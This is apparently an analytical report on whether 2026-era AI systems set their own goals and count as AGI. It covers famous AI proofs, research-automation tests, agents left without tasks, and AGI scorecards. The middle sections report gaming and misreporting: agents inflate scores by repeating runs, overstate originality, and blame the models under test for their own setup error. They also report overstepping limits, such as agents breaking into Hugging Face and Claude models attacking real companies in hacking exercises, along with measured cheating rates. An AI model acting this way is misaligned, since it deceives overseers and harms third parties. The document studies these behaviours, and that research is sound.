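Claude had less human guidance with another famous problem. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made a conjecture about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with $a$ and $b$ in the first row and $c$ and $d$ in the second, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, one takes a number from each row without using any column twice and multiplies them. The permanent is the sum of these products over every possible selection, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works through the table with 1 to 9 in order, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

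A table with 20 rows has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. The minus signs make a short cut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture is that the permanent has no comparable short cut that uses only addition and multiplication. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the better-known P ≠ NP problem remains open because an ordinary computer can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way, which allows more possible short cuts.

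Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026. Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with discovering its proof, writing the 70-page paper and producing the Lean version (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. On this account, Claude found both the approach and the details, whereas Alpöge had supplied much of the approach to the Riemann hypothesis.

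Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks the VP≠VNP result goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Two AI companies published proofs about four hours apart, and the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. This makes it less likely that success depended on one person's hint. But it also shows that little choice of problem was involved, since both companies had turned to a question that specialists had considered important for 47 years.

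The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem is about who supplied the approach. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that blow-up can happen without an outside force.

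If Buckmaster is right, people made the most important choice after the problem itself and the agents carried it through, but the agents may have found the method themselves if OpenAI is right. The proof is valid either way, so checking it can't show who had the idea.

### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In machine learning, a researcher may have a score to improve but still has to decide what to try and whether an improvement is real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of these skills from the research group Epoch AI. The agent has to invent a way of training language models that matches the gains from a recent paper it has never seen. In the paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

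Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models overstated the originality of their techniques in their write-ups.

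The models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better because the best score rises by chance. Suppose such a method scores 50 on average, and most runs land within two points of that. The best of ten runs will typically score about 53. The records show that both models recognised this and did it anyway, which is reward seeking. Repeated attempts wouldn't help in the same way with a checker like Lean, which rejects a false proof every time.

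A lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it. If a model can't match a method that was in its training data, its failure to invent one is weak evidence about its creativity.

Ideas can also look better before anyone tries them. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher as proposals. When reviewers judged the finished projects, without knowing where the ideas came from, the scores for the model's ideas fell more than those for the experts' ideas, and the advantage disappeared. The language model dates from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the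 study is a good reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which follows agents from an initial idea to a finished paper, warns against relying on an AI reviewer's scores alone.

Epoch AI also tests models on tasks drawn from its own staff's work, including some that require deciding what to investigate. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models were each given roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

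Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a 65% score is still a failed task, because a manager would send the work back. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them.

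*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

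Epoch had removed an easy chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks make AI look somewhat less useful than it is. Epoch also wrote the tasks, set the standard and graded the answers, and another organisation might value different things. The November findings are still relevant to problem choice, because a system that can't tell which of its results matter will probably also struggle to tell which questions matter. The October evidence is more favourable, because the models suggested directions fairly well. But Epoch judged those directions as proposals, and Si and his co-authors found that proposals can be misleading.

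### Whether choosing problems is still a human job

One reading of this evidence is that choosing problems is the part of research that remains human. Shalyt and colleagues noted that scientists rarely write down how they choose problems, and Jeannot argues that doctoral students learn to do it by working beside a supervisor. He considers it unproven that AI can fundamentally change how scientists see their subject.

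Alpöge showed this kind of judgement when he used one AI result to see which other problem had come within reach. After OpenAI's models settled the Ehrhart conjecture, a question in geometry, he studied the result further and noticed that it involved precise control over solutions to a difficult equation. He concluded that the Navier–Stokes problem would soon be solved. He also praised the people at OpenAI for their taste in choosing such problems.

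The other reading is that people have hardly ever asked AI to choose a problem. A company demonstrating its model has good reason to pick a famous one, because everyone will recognise the achievement and a computer can check it. A model told to prove VP ≠ VNP can't propose a better question. Similarly, if a doctoral student proves a conjecture her supervisor gave her, that doesn't show she couldn't have found one herself.

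Human scientists don't always choose their problems freely either. Jeannot describes the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by using AI agents throughout research. He thinks national security and industrial competition shape its priorities more than scientists do. If people can do important research on problems a ministry selected, choosing the overall problem can't be necessary for every kind of scientific ability.

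Some users have let models choose what to work on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recounts that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could. He also asked it for original academic research that was interesting and useful. But one person's trials can't show how often a model chooses well, or whether it chooses better than a researcher with the same time and resources.

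The evidence fits the second reading better for whole projects, because the famous results did not test problem choice. Within a project, AI systems already choose smaller problems constantly, such as which intermediate result to prove next. The weaknesses that Epoch found partly support the first reading, but they concern research and writing at one organisation, and Anthropic's best model scored considerably higher in November than in October.

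Case histories can't settle the matter because they have no control. Nobody knows how far Claude would have got with the Riemann hypothesis if Alpöge had not suggested an approach, or if a mathematician with half his knowledge had guided it. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same model many times on problems of similar difficulty, with different amounts of help. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP come closest to a repeated experiment, but the companies used different models and did not report their human guidance in a comparable form.

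Failures are also less visible than successes. ScienceNet, the Chinese site that carries 张's report, ran a headline in August 2026 about a failed attempt by Anthropic on the Riemann hypothesis. That failure made the news because the problem is famous. If a company tries 200 problems and announces only the five it solves, readers can't tell how often the model succeeds or whether someone steered it towards problems that suited it.

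A better test would have several models and several researchers in the same field each propose ten problems worth a year's work. The organisers would mix the proposals, draw some at random and give each the same time and computing power. Judges who did not know who had proposed each problem would then rate the resulting work. AI has made such an experiment much more practical in mathematics because it can do a lot of the work on each problem. The test's main weakness would be its deadline, because the importance of a result can take much longer to appear. Judges in 1737 would probably not have seen much future in Euler's rule about the bridges of Königsberg, which later led to graph theory.

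## What deployed agents do without a task or against their instructions

Companies rarely ask an AI system to choose its own problem, but a few researchers have left agents without a task and recorded what the agents did. Other evidence comes from an agent that ran a shop for months with vague instructions, and from agents that broke the rules of precise tasks. These cases are relevant to goal-setting because a goal that nobody gave a system should be easiest to see when the system has no instructions or departs from them.

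### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six of that year's leading models as agents, three times each. In the prompt, Szeider told every agent, "You have no external task and can do what you want." A language model normally stops once it has replied, so Szeider's software restarted each agent for ten cycles, each time giving it back its earlier thoughts and a note it had written to itself. The agent could store memories and write to a human operator, who replied but did not usually start conversations. It could not run code or act outside the system.

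In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project and worked on it without being asked. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 chose ant colonies, which have inspired methods for finding short routes. It proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics, wrote a program it had no means of running, and found four mistakes by reasoning through the code. Computer scientists had already tried repellent scents in such methods in the early 2000s.

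In the other 11 runs, the agent made itself the subject. Seven of these were philosophical. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, compared its identity to a jazz improvisation. In the remaining four, the agent experimented on itself. One agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and decided to predict only the general type of action. No agent in any run asked for more abilities or tried to keep going after its session ended.

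All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. The models all received the same prompt, so it can't explain the difference. Szeider thinks the patterns reflect the text and methods used in training rather than self-awareness. But he set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.2 or lower, so three matching runs are weaker evidence of a fixed tendency than they may seem.

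The prompt may well explain what the runs had in common. It described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that exists in cycles, which could easily lead the agent to wonder what it is. The operator also influenced the runs. He told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and the agent then picked emergence as its first topic. In all nine runs of the three models that wrote to the operator most often, the agents studied themselves. The conversations may have encouraged this, or agents that study themselves may have more to ask.

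The o3 agent came fairly close to goal-setting, since it chose an aim and kept to it. However, the software running the agent included the agent's own plan in its input at the start of each cycle, which may be why it persisted.

Anthropic saw a narrower pattern in 2025 when it let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other after telling them, for example, that they had complete freedom. The model's system card describes 200 conversations of 30 turns, nearly all of which soon turned to consciousness. Most then moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, sometimes ending in emoji or blank messages. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this. The same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations where the model had been given a task or role, so the offer of freedom was not the only cause.

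Feedback between the copies is a plausible explanation. Two copies of a model share every slight tendency, and each responds to what the other has just written. If every reply is a little warmer than the one before, a conversation that starts with a polite greeting can reach hymn-like praise after 30 turns, even if neither copy had that as a goal. Pairing Claude with a different model would help test this, because the second model would not share all of Claude's tendencies.

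### Preferences that depend on the question

A system with aims of its own should want roughly the same things in different settings. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this consistency in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models repeatedly choose between two outcomes, then calculated the value those choices implied for each outcome. More capable models chose more consistently. Some of the implied values were disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others.

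Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to questions about cultural values could change a great deal with small changes in the questions' format, which is a reason to doubt that such answers are evidence of an aim. Forcing a choice adds to the problem, because a model that is indifferent between two outcomes still has to name one. Even perfectly consistent answers might only reproduce a ranking that is common in the training text. They would be better evidence if the model also acted on them when doing so made its assigned job harder.

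Szeider's study contains an extreme example of how much the preceding text can affect a model's answers. He asked the models to rate their own experience from 1, for none at all, to 10, for a mental life as rich as a human's. Grok 4 rated itself 1 after each of its own runs. When Szeider switched it into Claude Sonnet 4's runs, so that Claude's musings appeared as Grok's own earlier output, its average rating was 9.3. This doesn't show that a model's goals would change as easily as its ratings.

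### A shop with a loose brief

An agent that works for months has more opportunity to develop aims than one that runs for ten cycles. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Co-founder Axel Backlund said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that the company wanted to understand how models behave in situations it expects to become common.

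Accounts of Luna's brief differ slightly. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Andon Labs wrote in a blog post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, that it handed over the space for Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it". Either way, Luna had to decide what kind of shop to open and how to run it. It concluded it needed human staff, advertised the jobs, interviewed people by phone and hired some.

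The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop full of candles, with high prices and no price tags. Luna, the AI running the shop, made mistakes with the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and blames Luna's poor judgement in leaving rent unpaid and granting staff leave too readily.

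New shops often lose money, and without a similar human-run shop to compare, nobody can tell how much of the loss Luna caused. Backlund's impression soon after the opening was that Luna could do each part of the job but might lack something strategic.

The loss is even weaker evidence of what Luna was aiming at. Luna might have granted leave freely because it put the staff's welfare above profit, an aim nobody had given it. More probably, it did so because models trained to be helpful tend to agree to requests, whoever makes them. An earlier experiment supports the second explanation. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and it lost money partly because customers talked it into discounts. Andon Labs could test the two explanations by having an employee ask Luna for something against her own interests, such as a week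 of double shifts. Luna would hesitate if it cared about her welfare, but would schedule the shifts if it was merely in the habit of agreeing.

### Breaking in to learn about the grader

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the agents' motives. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

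Each agent in the test had to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be beaten that way, so agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

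The agents had already found a way to produce the secret codes. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a code improperly. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have got full marks by handing in the codes. Their days of extra work make sense only as an attempt to satisfy an imagined grader, which is strong evidence of reward seeking.

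Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others information, and one described this in its reasoning as altruistic. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Neither the instructions nor the scoring rule called for helping other agents, so this is the part of the incident that most resembles goal-setting.

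More ordinary explanations exist, however. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents. The agents may also have treated messages from one another as instructions. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because the recruiting agents looked for agents that had nearly used up their budget or expected to be disqualified. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit.

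The investigators did not examine how training produced any of this behaviour. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Flattering descriptions of motives, such as altruism, therefore need particular caution.

More than 90% of the agents active on the message board before the attack took part in it. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. The rate could be this high because the agents shared a motive from the start or because they influenced one another. These explanations are hard to tell apart from transcripts alone, but an experimenter can separate them by controlling what each agent sees.

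*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

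The effect lasted beyond the original task. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work on display, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A model's cheating rate therefore depends partly on what it has recently seen, so a single figure for how often it cheats can be misleading.

### Reckless pursuit of an assigned task

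Claude models also broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. In September, after a longer investigation, the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

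The investigators reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have stopped it. It acknowledged a greater risk of harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its behaviour evidently did not depend mainly on its stated belief that the targets were simulated.

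Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model, used for internal research, stopped as soon as it realised that the internet was real. In most reruns it continued, so its original decision to stop may have been due to luck rather than a firm principle.

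Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness, in that the models kept trying to solve their task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, in that they interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise and broke into other systems only after finding that it couldn't. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but METR has agreed to carry out an independent assessment.

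In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might therefore do this less often in a real system, but the original incidents are a reason not to rely on a model's description of its surroundings.

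### How often agents cheat

Incidents show that a behaviour occurs, but calculating its rate requires counting the occasions when it could have occurred. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated. The table shows eight of these models. Some of its figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

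| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models cheat at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training capable agents does not inevitably produce the higher rate. Capable models also do not necessarily cheat more, since GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of all.

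Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that "cheating" here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may not have been trying to raise a score. It did what the request literally said but ignored what the people sharing the space would have wanted, which is a failure of instruction following. A high rate in the table therefore doesn't show how much of the cheating was reward seeking.

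Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 found a narrower range. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of hacking tasks, with GPT-5.4 highest at 67 attempts in 475 runs. The institute thinks the rate depends heavily on training methods and says that cheating need not involve a human-like intention to deceive. Asking the models whether they cheated is not much help, since *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit it.

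In everyday use, people complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that chase scores. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labelling 43.4% as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may not notice when an agent games a test, so the true share of reward hacking could be higher. The collection also doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't count the occasions when they behaved well.

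### What a broken instruction shows

It is tempting to read disobedience as a sign that a machine has developed its own will. Suppose a courier's boss tells him to deliver a parcel by noon and not to exceed the speed limit. He is late, so he speeds. He has broken an instruction, but only to carry out another one from the same person. The case for caution about AI agents starts from this kind of conflict:

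1. A task specification usually contains both an aim and limits on how to pursue it. An agent that crosses a limit to reach the aim has disobeyed, but its aim still comes from the task. Anthropic's findings about Claude fit this description.
2. An agent may cross a limit because it has misunderstood where the limit lies. Opus 4.7 made this kind of mistake about which company it could attack.
3. An agent that cheats for a score has an aim that its instructions didn't mention. But it still takes its standard of success from the grader, or from what it imagines the grader wants, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.
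4. An agent may be obeying or copying other agents. Vaid's experiments show that copying alone can greatly increase cheating.
5. A broken instruction is therefore evidence of goal-setting only to the extent that none of these explanations accounts for it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping the task and some deception. The deception doesn't change the argument, because an agent can deceive people in pursuit of a goal it was trained to have, just as a student can cheat only to get the grade that school taught him to want.

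Obedience also doesn't show that an agent lacks an aim of its own, since the agent might follow every instruction for months if none of them conflicted with that aim. The most informative cases are those in which the agent can pursue its aim only by giving up something that its instructions call for or its grader rewards.

The agents that risked their own tasks for others in July are the best candidates for such a test. OpenAI has shut down the research model that most of them used, but it could train a similar one without any practice in collaboration. Each copy would get a solvable task with its own grader, and would meet another agent that was stuck but hadn't asked for help. Helping would take time the copy needed for its own task. If copies helped anyway, and also did so when the task was to translate a novel or plan a railway timetable, neither the instructions nor the score would explain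 it. As with the rats and the spoiled food, the experimenters could then check for habit by making the help worthless and seeing whether the copies stopped helping.

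## Expert scorecards and surveys on current systems

An experiment or incident usually provides evidence about only one or two capacities. Judging whether a whole system is generally intelligent requires deciding which capacities count and how much of each is enough. Some researchers have done this with scorecards that add up a system's abilities, while surveys ask experts for their overall view. In September 2026, two executives simply announced that AGI had arrived.

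### Two announcements

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

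Brockman came closer to naming a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The interviewer suggested that AGI might be a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman thought the important thing was whether a model can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and that how it stores its memories was a detail. His criterion would include inferring goals but not setting them. He also said that people must keep control of AI forever. A scorecard that gave points for setting goals might therefore penalise Astra for behaving as OpenAI intended.

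Jensen Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September, without defining AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that Huang's post also promised 400,000 more processors. Huang had made a similar declaration in March. According to TechSpot, his evidence was the popularity of AI agents. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted the March declaration with research papers that disagreed.

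A financial interest in a claim is a good reason to ask for a criterion that others can check, though it doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI's charter provides one by defining AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". However, EconoTimes (2026) notes in an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores that OpenAI published no result for the model on GDPval, the company's own test of such work.

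Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian magazine Information Age that economic value depends on wages, institutions and what societies choose to reward. If a country doubled its nurses' pay, for example, physical care would make up more of its economically valuable work, and an unchanged language model would be further from meeting OpenAI's definition.

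### The AGI Society's list of tests

The AGI Society, a research association, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and noted that none of these tests is generally accepted for AGI.

Besides its ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the Society's table instead cites "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed aspects of intelligence.

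Using older evidence is reasonable for the Turing test, because a newer model can probably converse at least as well as its predecessors. It is less reasonable for the Lovelace Test, the test most directly about origination, because the result depends on how well designers understand the particular system.

The table below covers nine of the tests on the Society's list and gives the capacity that each comes closest to testing.

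| Test | What the system has to do | Closest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Converse like a person | None |
| Lovelace Test | Produce something its designers can't explain | Origination |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Win unfamiliar games without instructions | Goal inference |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Earn rewards in computer-generated worlds | None |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Pass any test made from the objects in a room | None |
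| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | None |
| Robot Student Test | Earn a university degree | None |
| Employment Test | Do jobs that people are paid to do | None |
| Robot Scientist | Form hypotheses and test them in a laboratory | Origination |

A system might need several of the capacities to do well on these tests. For example, a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find the cups, and would benefit from having looked around beforehand. But none of the nine specifically tests reward-free learning or requires a system to choose its own aim, so Astra could pass them all without settling the dispute about goal-setting.

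The Society also warns against giving one model credit for another's work. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, it said a more capable internal model had found the proof and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The result is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence about Astra, the model Brockman and Huang were praising.

### Ten abilities and one total

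In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) specified what the September announcements left out. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their criteria are ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results. They adapted their tests from tests psychologists give people, and set the pass mark at 100%.

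Each ability is worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

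The separate scores are more useful than the total. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90%, and so would one that lost a single point on each ability. A reader could not tell from the total which system would forget its earlier conversations.

Most of the scorecard concerns set tasks, but parts of it come close to three of the four capacities:

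- Goal inference: a skill called adaptation, one of five under on-the-spot reasoning, means working out an unstated rule from feedback. For example, someone sorts cards and hears only "right" or "wrong" until she realises that the rule is to sort by colour. The feedback after each card makes this easier than inferring a goal in silence.
- Reward-free learning: memory storage includes remembering a story or an event later, but not deciding what to explore.
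- Origination: one part of memory retrieval is producing many ideas on a given subject. It measures how quickly the ideas come, and they need not be new to anyone else.

Goal-setting earns no points. Planning does, but Hendrycks and colleagues define it as finding steps towards a specific goal.

GPT-5's zero for memory storage conflicts with Brockman's view that the method of remembering is a detail. He said models get surprisingly far by writing notes to themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, because a system can sometimes do a task by compensating for an ability it lacks. A person with amnesia can run a household by keeping an excellent diary, but a doctor would still say her memory was impaired. Whether a model's notes should count as memory depends on whether the scorecard is meant to measure what a system can get done or how closely its mind resembles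 a human one.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a result for a 2025 model and doesn't show how much distance remained when Astra appeared. Anyone can score newer models by hand, but two assessors may reach different totals.

### Levels, profiles and ten hard tasks

Google DeepMind's 2023 scale rates how well a system performs separately from how broad its abilities are, instead of setting a single pass mark. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. A general system must also be able to learn new skills, so the rating depends partly on abilities beyond a fixed list of tasks. The scale treats autonomy separately because people may choose to use a very capable system as a simple tool. A system can therefore reach the top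 level without setting any goals.

DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, followed this in March 2026 with a framework that divides cognition into ten faculties. Goal inference fits under one of them, social cognition, because understanding other people includes working out what they want. The framework produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which is harder to report briefly than a percentage.

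Any such scale also needs a reliability threshold. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if it has to succeed 50% of the time, but only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. An employer who can check the work might accept a 50% success rate, but a hospital would probably find even 80% too low.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check. Three much harder tasks are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize,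 writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement.

Without those three, only seven tasks remain, so a system needs at least one prize-worthy achievement to reach eight. Almost no human would pass. Yet Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises him for switching to the ten tasks when he replied to Huang. The criticism is partly fair because the two standards are very different, but Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra, since he and Brundage published them before the 2025 definition.

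The ten tasks give more weight to the four capacities than the other scorecards do. Learning a new game can require goal inference, and a Nobel-worthy discovery would normally require origination. A system that writes a great book with little human involvement also has to decide what the book is about, even though someone asked it for a book. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned news digest, reports Marcus's view that Astra met only one or two of the criteria. AI made the clearest progress in 2026 on the games and the formal proofs.

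Forrester, a consultancy, agrees with Huang that AGI has arrived, but only at the first of four stages. It expects a "competent" AGI to carry out connected tasks over several days within one domain, under close supervision. This description does not require a system to set its own goals.

A framework can include goal-setting without providing a way to measure it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reviews ways of evaluating agents and counts the ability to form objectives as part of goal-directed behaviour. But the navigation tests it describes, for example, give the agent its destination. An agent that reaches it by a 20-metre route when the shortest is 10 metres scores 0.5, regardless of how the destination was chosen.

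### Surveys of researchers

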